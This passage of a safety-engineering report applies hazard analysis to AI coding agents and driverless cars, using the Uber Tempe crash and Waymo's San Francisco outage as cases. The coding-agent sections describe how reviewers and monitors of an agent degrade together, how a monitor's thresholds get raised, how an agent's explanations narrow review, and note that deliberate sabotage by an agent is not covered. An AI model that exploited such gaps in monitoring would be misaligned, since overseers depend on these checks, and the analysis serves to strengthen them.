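A coupling exists when the output of one function is an aspect of another. For instance, the review rules are an output of the people who set policy and a control on merging. If those people write a vague rule, it affects every review.

### Six functions and where they meet

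Carlucci and colleagues describe the coding deployment with six functions.

| Function | Who or what performs it | How it normally varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | The developer | The request is precise or vague; the developer checks the agent's actions or approves them by reflex |
| Generate and execute code changes | The agent | The code is correct or subtly wrong; the explanation is accurate or misleading |
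| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks and a human reviewer | The reviewer reads closely or skims |
| Monitor the agent's activity | Monitoring software and analysts | The risk score is right, wrong or late |
| Provide computers and infrastructure | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set policies and permissions | The safety team, managers and security staff | Treated as stable, except in the pattern of drift |

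Most of the variation combines in the third function, where the reviewer has to make one decision based on the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. The monitor examines a session only after it ends, so the reviewer may approve the change before the score arrives.

To keep the model manageable, Carlucci and colleagues left out several aspects, including deadlines and limits on the reviewer's time. They treat that time as always available, but one of the main patterns in their results depends on reviewers having too little of it. A company that repeats the analysis should include limits on reviewers' time.

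### Controls that drift together

The study describes four patterns in which ordinary variation could lead to loss of control. In the first, the company's safeguards weaken together over weeks or months because they are subject to the same pressures, such as the desire to work faster and fatigue from false alarms. The types of adjustment below come mostly from the study, but the story and numbers are invented.

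1. In January, the agent proposes 400 changes a week. Reviewers have 200 hours a week for them, or 30 minutes each. The monitor flags 30 sessions a week, which is as many as the analysts can read.
2. In February, an engineer gives the agent access to an extra tool for a two-week job. The job ends, but nobody withdraws the access.
3. By April, the agent proposes 800 changes a week and the monitor flags 60 sessions. Most are false alarms, so the analysts raise the threshold until the number falls back to 30.
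4. By June, there are 1,600 changes a week. Reviewers still have 200 hours, which is now seven and a half minutes per change. The analysts raise the threshold again.

Everyone in this example acts reasonably, but more harmful changes can still get through. Suppose one change in 400 is harmful. In January, that makes one harmful change a week. Reviewers miss one in ten of these and the monitor misses one in five, so one in 50 gets past both, or about one a year. In June, there are four harmful changes a week. Reviewers now miss four in ten and the monitor misses six in ten, so 24 in 100 get past both, or about one a week.

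Reviewers now miss four times as large a share of mistakes, the monitor misses three times as large a share, and the agent writes four times as much code. Together, these changes let 48 times as many mistakes through, and even more if reviewers and the monitor tend to miss the same kinds of mistake.

The company might not notice any of this. The number of alerts looks stable because the higher threshold keeps it at 30 a week. Each adjustment may also be too small to trigger a management-of-change review. Carlucci and colleagues connect this to the missing policy owners, since someone responsible for all the rules would have a reason to look at the adjustments together.

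Drift is not inevitable, because the company could hire more reviewers as the number of changes grows, or a better model could make fewer harmful changes. If only one change in 20,000 were harmful by June, the total would be about the same as in January. The pattern gives a company a reason to measure its review capacity and the rate of harmful changes, but the company can't use it to predict either one.

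### A new model, old tests and a persuasive explanation

Safeguards can also become outdated as soon as a company replaces the model behind the agent, since the monitor and the review rules are still tuned to the old model's behavior. OpenAI's experience with its long-task model fits this pattern because the new model failed in ways that the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI then used the incidents to write new tests and began to monitor where a whole sequence of actions was leading. The case also shows that a company can discover the mismatch during limited use, before most employees have the model.

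According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic added a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before wider internal use as an agent. This resembles a management-of-change review. It could catch problems that appear within a day, but probably not those that develop over weeks of use.

In the third pattern, the codebase gradually fills with the agent's own work. The agent reads existing code before each task, including its own earlier changes. Suppose it wrongly assumes that a missing date means today, and writes code and a test based on that assumption. The next time it works on the program, it finds the matching code and test and writes more code in the same way. After a year, dozens of tests pass only if the mistake is present. A developer who corrects it will see those tests fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

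The study's requirements include keeping the criteria and tools for evaluating an agent independent of it. For ordinary code, this could mean that people write a set of important tests from the specification and the agent can't edit them. People also make wrong assumptions about dates, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the agent.

In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation of a change narrows what the reviewer checks. Suppose the agent writes, "This makes the nightly backup faster by skipping files that have not changed." The reviewer confirms that the program skips unchanged files but does not notice that it also skips every file with an accent in its name. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time will tend to confirm the agent's account instead of forming an independent view of the code.

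Doctors in the trial in Pakistan did worse with flawed AI advice, which makes it plausible that a coding agent's explanations could mislead reviewers. But those doctors were making diagnoses rather than reviewing code, and the hazard analysis includes no measurements of its own. Explanations also help reviewers, who would otherwise have to guess what a change is for. A company could show reviewers the code first and the explanation afterwards, though this might slow reviews.

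### How much weight the patterns can bear

FRAM is meant for analysing work as done, and Hollnagel expects analysts to draw on experience of how the system operates. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed work as imagined, because they had only public documents. If they had spent a week with the reviewers, they might have found that reviewers routinely ask the agent to split large changes into small ones, which would weaken the pattern of drift, or that reviewers approve each other's changes without reading them on Friday afternoons.

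The study also covers only combinations that make things worse. Hollnagel recommends understanding how an activity normally succeeds before explaining how it could fail. The study doesn't describe a typical case in which a reviewer catches a mistake, so it gives a company little help in deciding which habits to protect.

Another limit is that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The four patterns don't require an agent that deliberately works against the safeguards, so they are relevant to ordinary coding tools. But they would not describe what happened if an agent did work against the safeguards, and a company can't use them to rule out sabotage.

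FRAM normally assumes technology is predictable, too. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption because a coding agent's work varies about as much as a person's, and the agent produces it much faster.

Language models helped with all three analyses. For STPA, one model generated about 250 ways unsafe commands could arise, and a separate copy grouped them into about 30 types. For FRAM, a model helped find couplings and suggested patterns. Carlucci and colleagues checked the output and describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list. Checking removes bad suggestions but doesn't reveal what the model failed to suggest. If language models tend to overlook certain weaknesses in other language models, that tendency would matter most here.

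The researchers discarded two of their early patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. This is reassuring, because a method that never ruled anything out would be of little use. They did not rank the remaining patterns, and they expect other analysts could reach different results from the same documents.

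### Operating data that would test the patterns

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track how much agent activity they monitor, how long people take to act on an alert, how many changes the agent proposes compared with the time reviewers have, how good a sample of reviews is, and how many permission exceptions exist and how old they are. The table builds on these measures. Its last two rows and the results in the right-hand column are suggestions that do not come from the study.

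| Pattern | Data to collect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls drift together | Changes per hour of review; alert thresholds; age of exceptions; share of known faults that reviewers find | Reviewers and the monitor find as large a share of faults after a year of growth as before |
| A model replaced overnight | The monitor's accuracy before and after each new model | Accuracy stays the same from the first day |
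| A codebase full of the agent's work | Faults found by the agent's tests and by independent tests | Both sets find the same faults |
| Reviewers anchored by explanations | Faults found by reviewers who see the explanation first, last or not at all | The order makes no difference |

To measure the share of faults that reviewers find, a company has to know how many there were. It could add harmless faults to copies of real changes and mix those copies into the reviewers' work. Counting only the faults that people report would be misleading, because reviewers who skim also report fewer faults.

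Some of the data probably exist already. Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of about 1,000 moderately serious alerts that people escalated over five months. If OpenAI recorded when each alert appeared and when somebody acted on it, it could calculate the delays without a new study.

Current AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose figures like these. Publishing all of them could expose weaknesses, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor would need the individual cases as well as the averages, because an average response time of 30 minutes could include an alert that waited two days.

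## Driverless cars: what accidents and breakdowns revealed

The patterns in the coding-agent study describe accidents that have not happened, so we can't check them against real cases. Driverless cars have had accidents and breakdowns, some with detailed public records. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018 after its only operator stopped watching the road. In San Francisco, driverless taxis blocked streets during a power cut in 2025 because remote staff received more requests than they could answer. For both events, we can ask what a joint analysis of the software, documentation and operators should have found beforehand.

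### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

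| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
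| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the steering wheel |

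The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected the woman early enough to stop, but it discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and did not track her steady path across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to lessen the impact.

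A rough calculation from the NTSB's data suggests that removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. The system limited how quickly braking could build up, so if it had started braking at that moment, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, a speed that pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

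Fixing the classification problem would have given the car more time. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about.

### Two safeguards removed

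The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking system. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. An STPA team would look for this kind of conflict between controllers.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its automatic braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

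Uber also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. Previously, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator. The remaining operator had nobody beside her to notice a hazard or remind her to watch the road, and she sometimes had to look away to use the tablet.

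The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not, and her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred without incident on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

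Uber's rules prohibited phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of this operator before the crash.

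The group had no formal safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management.

### The crash as a control problem

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) can be used to investigate such a case without starting from the last person to act. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) calls CAST the "sister-process" of STPA because both use the same kind of control diagram, and lists the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster among the cases CAST has been used to investigate.

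Unlike STPA, which starts from a design, CAST starts from a loss. The team identifies the controllers that failed to prevent the loss and asks what each was responsible for, what model of the situation it had, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The team then looks for problems involving several controllers, such as missing feedback or two people who each assumed the other would act.

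The table below is an illustrative CAST analysis based on facts the NTSB collected. The NTSB did not use CAST, and some of the beliefs and reasons in the table are inferences.

| Controller | Responsibility | Belief, or process model | Action | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Avoid obstacles | The object is stationary or moving along the next lane | Keeps going, then delays braking | It follows its design |
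| Operator | Watch the road and take over | The car is coping, as usual | Looks at her phone | She has completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand |
| Engineers | Make the system safe enough to test | An attentive operator will deal with emergencies | Delay braking and switch off the Volvo brake | False alarms cause violent braking, and the two systems interfere |
| Test managers | Staff the cars and supervise operators | The tablet makes the job manageable for one person | Remove the second operator and rarely check recordings | Operators have had three weeks of training, and Uber can run more cars |
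| Arizona's transport department | Oversee testing on public roads | Companies will manage the risks themselves | Requires no safety plan | The governor's order does not tell it to ask for one |

The engineers' row depends on an attentive operator, but the managers' decisions made inattention more likely and harder to detect. Each decision had a practical justification, but nobody had the job of checking whether the decisions were safe in combination. A safety manager with the authority to compare them could have insisted that Uber keep either the second operator or the Volvo brake.

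Asking why an action seemed reasonable does not excuse it. The operator broke a rule she knew, and the NTSB described her longest look away as deliberate. But replacing her would have given another person the same dull task with little supervision. Legal responsibility is a separate matter. *What's my role?* (Ryan and colleagues, 2024) uses the crash to demonstrate a method for modelling responsibility, and notes that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

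The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's behaviour as a contributing factor, because she crossed outside a crosswalk and had taken drugs that can impair judgement. Uber had no control over her behaviour, but it did control how its car responded to people in the road.

### From the driver's seat to a remote office

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It went back to using two operators per car and added a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Uber's engineers had resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing the frequency of their own radars and working with Volvo on a rule for conflicting commands.

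Waymo now runs a commercial taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat, whereas in 2019 the NTSB wrote that every production car on public roads still needed a person to monitor the road or be ready to take over. Waymo's fleet had grown to about 3,000 cars by March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The cars drive themselves, but can send a request for guidance to staff in remote offices when the software is uncertain. Operators no longer have to watch the road for hours, but a few people now have to help many cars.

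### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

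Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars had few problems at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening the cars were encountering more dark traffic signals, and their requests to remote staff overloaded the team. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The full effect may have been larger, since San Francisco told the state regulator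 that its records cannot give a comprehensive view.

### How a queue forms

Waymo told a US senator that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. With 3,000 cars, that is about one assistant for every 43. The number on duty during the power cut may have been different, and Waymo declined to give the city its ratio of staff to operating cars.

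A small number of remote assistants can serve many cars well as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistants available to one city can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

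The real backlog would be more complicated. A waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the growth, but it may block other cars, which then need help too. Stanford CIS notes in an analysis of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and staff handle each car separately.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. The design relied on answers coming quickly, so that stopping to wait was safe. With a few dozen cars, they probably did come quickly. As the fleet grew, the same instruction to stop and wait became more dangerous.

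The guidance for emergency crews also depended on remote staff being available. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and crews could phone a hotline to have a car moved. But KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers had to call the hotline 31 times during the power cut, and that one waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had delayed both hotline answers and help for the cars. This was a common-cause failure, because crews needed the hotline most when the remote staff were already overloaded.

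A power cut can also disconnect the cars from the staff, in which case adding staff would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that an outage in San Francisco knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software determined how often the cars asked for help and the company decided how many people were available to answer. Waymo changed both its software and its operations. It gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", improved its staffing for major incidents, gave its hotline staff more training, and began to sort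 problems by urgency. It did not tell the city how many people it had added.

Cars that ask for help less often will depend less on remote staff, but they will also sometimes go when a person would have told them to wait. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another driver had already hit. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the car then began a further manoeuvre almost instantly, before remote staff could assess the situation, and dragged her underneath. A rule that cars must always wait for a person might have prevented this, but it would have made the queue in 2025 longer. Waymo's software update therefore needs a management-of-change review that covers the hazards of cars moving too soon and of cars waiting too long.

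A 2024 California law also gave companies until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders who call the hotline reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The rule does not cover requests from the cars. In August the state regulator allowed Waymo to expand into more of California after the company supplied further material on service disruptions, according to Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?*. Each new city adds cars that may need help, so Waymo will have to keep checking that it has enough staff for the largest likely surge.

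### Too little to do, and too much

Uber's operator had one car to watch and almost nothing to do, while Waymo's remote staff had more requests than they could answer. A camera that detects when an operator looks away and a larger remote team could each have addressed only one of these problems. An analyst who writes "human intervention" in the safeguards column needs to specify whether it could fail through inattention, overload or both.

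When nobody responded, Uber's cars kept moving, so a few seconds of inattention could kill someone. Waymo's cars stopped, which is usually safer for passengers and pedestrians but can delay an ambulance several streets away. An analysis that counted only collisions would miss that harm. For example, Waymo says its cars have had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, but even if that is correct, the figure leaves out patients whose ambulances arrived late.

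### Could anyone have known?

Familiar guide words and unsafe control actions cover the main hazards in both events, although that is easy to show in hindsight. The table's last column is more useful because it lists what people knew or had experienced before the events.

| Hazard | Guide word | Unsafe control action | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not expect someone to cross away from a crosswalk | "Other than" | The system gives no command to brake | Uber trained operators for such pedestrians, and operators met them routinely |
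| The operator does not take over | "No" | The operator does not brake while the system holds back | Uber had caught 18 operators using phones |
| The system forgets where an object has been | "Part of" | The command to brake comes too late | The rule was part of the software's design, but its danger may not have been recognised |
| Requests exceed staff capacity | "More" | Staff confirm too late that a car may go | Waymo had experienced smaller outages |

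The first row is the strongest evidence against the hindsight objection. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, but its software did not allow for such pedestrians. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. A team that included a trainer and a software engineer would have had a good chance of noticing the mismatch. As with Kletz's reactor, some people had the necessary knowledge, but it had not reached those who needed it.

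A team would have been much less certain to find the hazard in the third row. Somebody would have had to ask what happens when the classification keeps changing, and with hundreds of other combinations to discuss, the team might not have done so.

Finding a hazard also doesn't guarantee a team will give it enough weight. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these. But a team looking at this record in 2017 might reasonably have worried more about unnecessary braking than about a failure to brake, and might have approved the one-second delay.

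That team could still have asked what would protect a pedestrian during the delay. With Volvo's automatic braking turned off and the second operator gone, the only safeguard left was one person's attention. Listing the remaining safeguards would have shown this, even if no one had predicted the crash.

In San Francisco, the difficulty was the size of the surge in requests for remote help. Jain told the city that Waymo analyses demand for this help in great detail and can increase the supply. If it was already doing so in December, the analysis either did not cover such a large outage or assumed that extra staff could respond faster than they did. A team using the guide word "more" would have identified the problem, but would still have needed another way to estimate how many requests to expect.

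The team could avoid this by first working out how many requests a minute the staff can handle before cars wait longer than two minutes, and then deciding what the cars should do when requests exceed that rate. For example, the cars might stop accepting passengers and park before the queue forms. This plan would work for an earthquake or a network failure as well as a substation fire.

Companies can plan for crowds in the same way, often with more notice. KQED reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. The show was scheduled in advance, whereas nobody could have known the date of the substation fire.

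## Do these analyses find the hazards that matter?

After the crash in Tempe and the power cut in San Francisco, it was easy to list the hazards that an analysis should have found, but a team analysing a new deployment can't tell how many it has missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes one way to find out, which is to compare the causes the team identified with the incidents people report over the system's lifetime. Researchers often compare methods with each other instead, which is quicker.

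### Why incidents give a biased score

Comparing a hazard analysis with later incidents is misleading when the analysis succeeded, because hazards that have been removed don't cause accidents. For example, a team might find eight of a system's ten serious hazards, and the company might remove all eight. If the other two each cause an accident over the next five years, someone who compares the hazard log with the accidents will conclude that the team found nothing that mattered. If the company had ignored the team, all ten hazards might have caused accidents, and the same comparison would have shown that the team found 80% of them.

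A researcher could avoid this problem by choosing an old system with known accidents and giving its original design and procedures to a team unaware of those accidents. Kletz's reactor would be a good candidate, if the researcher could find chemical engineers who hadn't heard of it. The test would be harder to run on a language model, because its training data probably includes the accident report.

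### Different methods and different teams

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart attended tutorials on the methods and then used them to identify safety requirements for software. The researchers measured how complete the results were and how long the students took. STPA was the most effective, followed by failure mode analysis and fault trees, but STPA took the most time.

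Some of STPA's advantage may come from the extra time, since a student who spent another hour on a fault tree would probably find more too. The participants were also beginners, and the researchers planned a further study with professional analysts. They did not build the software and count its accidents. The result modestly favours STPA for people who have the time, but it doesn't help a chemical plant decide whether to replace HAZOP, which the experiment did not include.

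The choice of team could matter as much as the choice of method. Siddique (2026) writes in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, and considers this legitimate disagreement. He doesn't cite an experiment, but the team that did the HAZOP of Kletz's reactor lacked a programmer's knowledge, which makes the claim plausible.

Differences between two teams' lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, a second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. The two teams together found 36, so both missed about four.

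This estimate assumes the teams work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the night shift, they will agree closely and wrongly conclude that almost no hazards are left to find.

The estimate also depends on how the analysts decide that two entries describe the same hazard, so a claim that two analyses "overlap by 40%" means little without the matching rule. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. An early version compared labels, and reported total disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controller. The researchers switched to comparing words. Comparing meanings instead raised the share of matching entries by a further 43 to 61 percentage points, although some of these matches may have been too generous.

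### What a longer list can hide

A team can easily make its list of hazards longer by describing the same hazard in several ways. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the language model GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They listed 20 groups of people or organisations with a stake in it, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. It then merged similar hazards under the researchers' supervision, which left 50.

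The first list was 23 times as long as the second but did not necessarily cover more. At five minutes per entry, a developer would need about 97 hours to review the first list and about four hours for the second.

Merging can also go too far and combine hazards that need different fixes. One of the 50 entries is that the chatbot recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". Walkers sent to sensitive areas might disturb nesting birds, which a map of protected areas would help prevent. The chatbot would need current weather warnings to avoid sending walkers into conditions that might kill them. A developer who adds only the map could mark the whole entry as resolved.

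Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They chose these to illustrate the method, not necessarily because they ranked them above the others. But a company that stopped there would have no safeguards for the other 47 hazards, and a walker in a storm would be unprotected.

The most useful finding came later in the analysis, after the researchers had added a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. They noticed that nothing in their design ensured that an operator looked at it or acted on what it showed, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check with the operator. This finding could matter more than hundreds of entries about personalisation. Hong and colleagues do not measure the quality of their list, and they warn that an analysis of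 this size can turn into paperwork.

### Rae's criticism and how AI teams work

In a 2020 manifesto for "reality-based safety science", Rae and colleagues questioned the usefulness of some hazard analysis methods because it is unclear how practitioners use them. According to *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), they argued that professionals analyse hazards mainly because regulations require it, not because research has shown that the methods work. The methods may still work, but a company that runs a HAZOP to satisfy an inspector has little reason to find out whether it made the plant safer.

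Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people who work with AI or other complex systems, for half an hour each. Only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets and had to update them by hand. One interviewee had introduced a new method at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule. Another said colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may know best how users will misread a screen.

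Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a written record could make them liable. One company instead paid a bonus to employees who reported a possible failure that later occurred. This rewards people for speaking up, but an employee whose warning leads to a repair that prevents the failure gets nothing.

The researchers contacted 37 people through personal connections and referrals to get these eight interviews, and two participants asked to see the questions first to get approval. People who care about hazards were probably more willing to talk, so the typical AI team may do less about them than these interviews suggest. The interviews also predate current AI products and the laws that apply to them.

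Martelaro and colleagues agree with much of Rae's description but think the main problem is that existing methods don't fit fast software development. All eight interviewees thought hazards were important to consider, so better tools might lead them to do hazard analysis more often. Hong and colleagues similarly argue for using language models to reduce the cost and expertise it requires. Both replies explain why people neglect hazard analysis, but neither shows that doing more of it would prevent harm. Showing that would require cases in which an analysis changed what happened.

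### Google's on-call engineers

Google claims to have several such cases. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) describe some of them in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, the slides for a workshop held on 23 March. The workshop exercise concerns Google's site reliability engineers, who respond when an important online service fails. Participants begin by reading the engineers' On-Call Primer, then use it to draw a control diagram showing the controller, its commands and its feedback.

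The exercise concerns a rollback command, which returns a service to its previous version. An engineer should roll back if the service is producing errors linked to a new version. Participants look for situations in which rolling back would be unsafe, for example because the old version has a security flaw, and situations in which failing to roll back would be unsafe. They then look for causes in four places.

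| Where the problem lies | Example from the exercise |
|---|---|
| The engineer's decision | The engineer sees errors but thinks users are unaffected because no customer has complained |
| The feedback | The monitoring checks one part of the service, and the errors are in another |
| The path of the command | A temporary freeze on changes blocks the rollback |
| The service itself | Somebody has applied an emergency fix by hand, and the service refuses to overwrite it |

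In the last row, the engineer acted sensibly in applying the fix, and stopping software from overwriting such fixes is also sensible. But the fix and this protection together disable the rollback, perhaps when the next engineer needs it. The simple rule for when to roll back does not cover this case.

A primer describes how work is supposed to be done, which may differ from what happens in practice. Klein is a site reliability engineer at Google and could supply what the primer leaves out, but a company that copies the exercise should include someone who has been on call recently.

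The slides report that analysts found seven critical design flaws in 26 engineer hours, apparently in a service that deals with road disruptions. Google had already approved the design and was ready to release it. According to the slides, finding the flaws through testing or after release would have taken weeks or months, and the analysis prevented a major outage for all users in one region.

These figures come from the presenters, two of whom work for Google. The third, John Thomas of MIT, has helped develop STPA. The slides don't list the seven flaws, explain what counts as "critical", or compare STPA with another review of the same design. If the flaws were as serious as the presenters believe, they are good evidence that Google's usual approval process missed something. The claim about the outage is weaker because it depends on what would have happened without the analysis.

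Another claim would be easier to check. According to the slides, analysts several times identified a flaw weeks before it led to a major outage. To judge this record, we would also need to know how many of the flaws they listed never caused an outage, and how many outages they failed to predict. Google could publish both numbers without revealing how its services work. These cases also show that finding a flaw weeks in advance did not always prevent the outage.

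The Google presenters conclude that STPA takes less time than finding the same flaws later. This can be true even though the students in Stuttgart took longer with STPA than with the other methods of analysis.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can draft a hazard analysis much faster than people can, and Carlucci and colleagues used them to do this for a coding agent. But the model, its instructions and the engineer who checks the draft are also an AI deployment, with its own hazards. For example, the engineer might approve an analysis that omits something important.

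In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model without human help. They gave each model the same piping and instrumentation diagram and instructions, and compared its worksheet with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated were valid.

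The two results can differ so much because a scenario can be worded almost like a correct one and still make no sense. If the experts write "the valve closes, so the cooling water stops and the reactor overheats", and a model writes "the valve opens, so the cooling water stops and the reactor overheats", only one word differs. The similarity score would still be high, but a chemical engineer would reject the model's sentence at once.

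Gemini generated the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of these were valid, and someone would have to find them among the rest. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures, which is a serious weakness because an interlock is often a stronger safeguard than an instruction.

These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones would probably produce more valid scenarios. People can also help. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried STPA with ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone, but thought a carefully designed collaboration between it and people might do better than human experts. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome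 Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of a hazard analysis for self-driving vehicles as they could and still considered expert review crucial.

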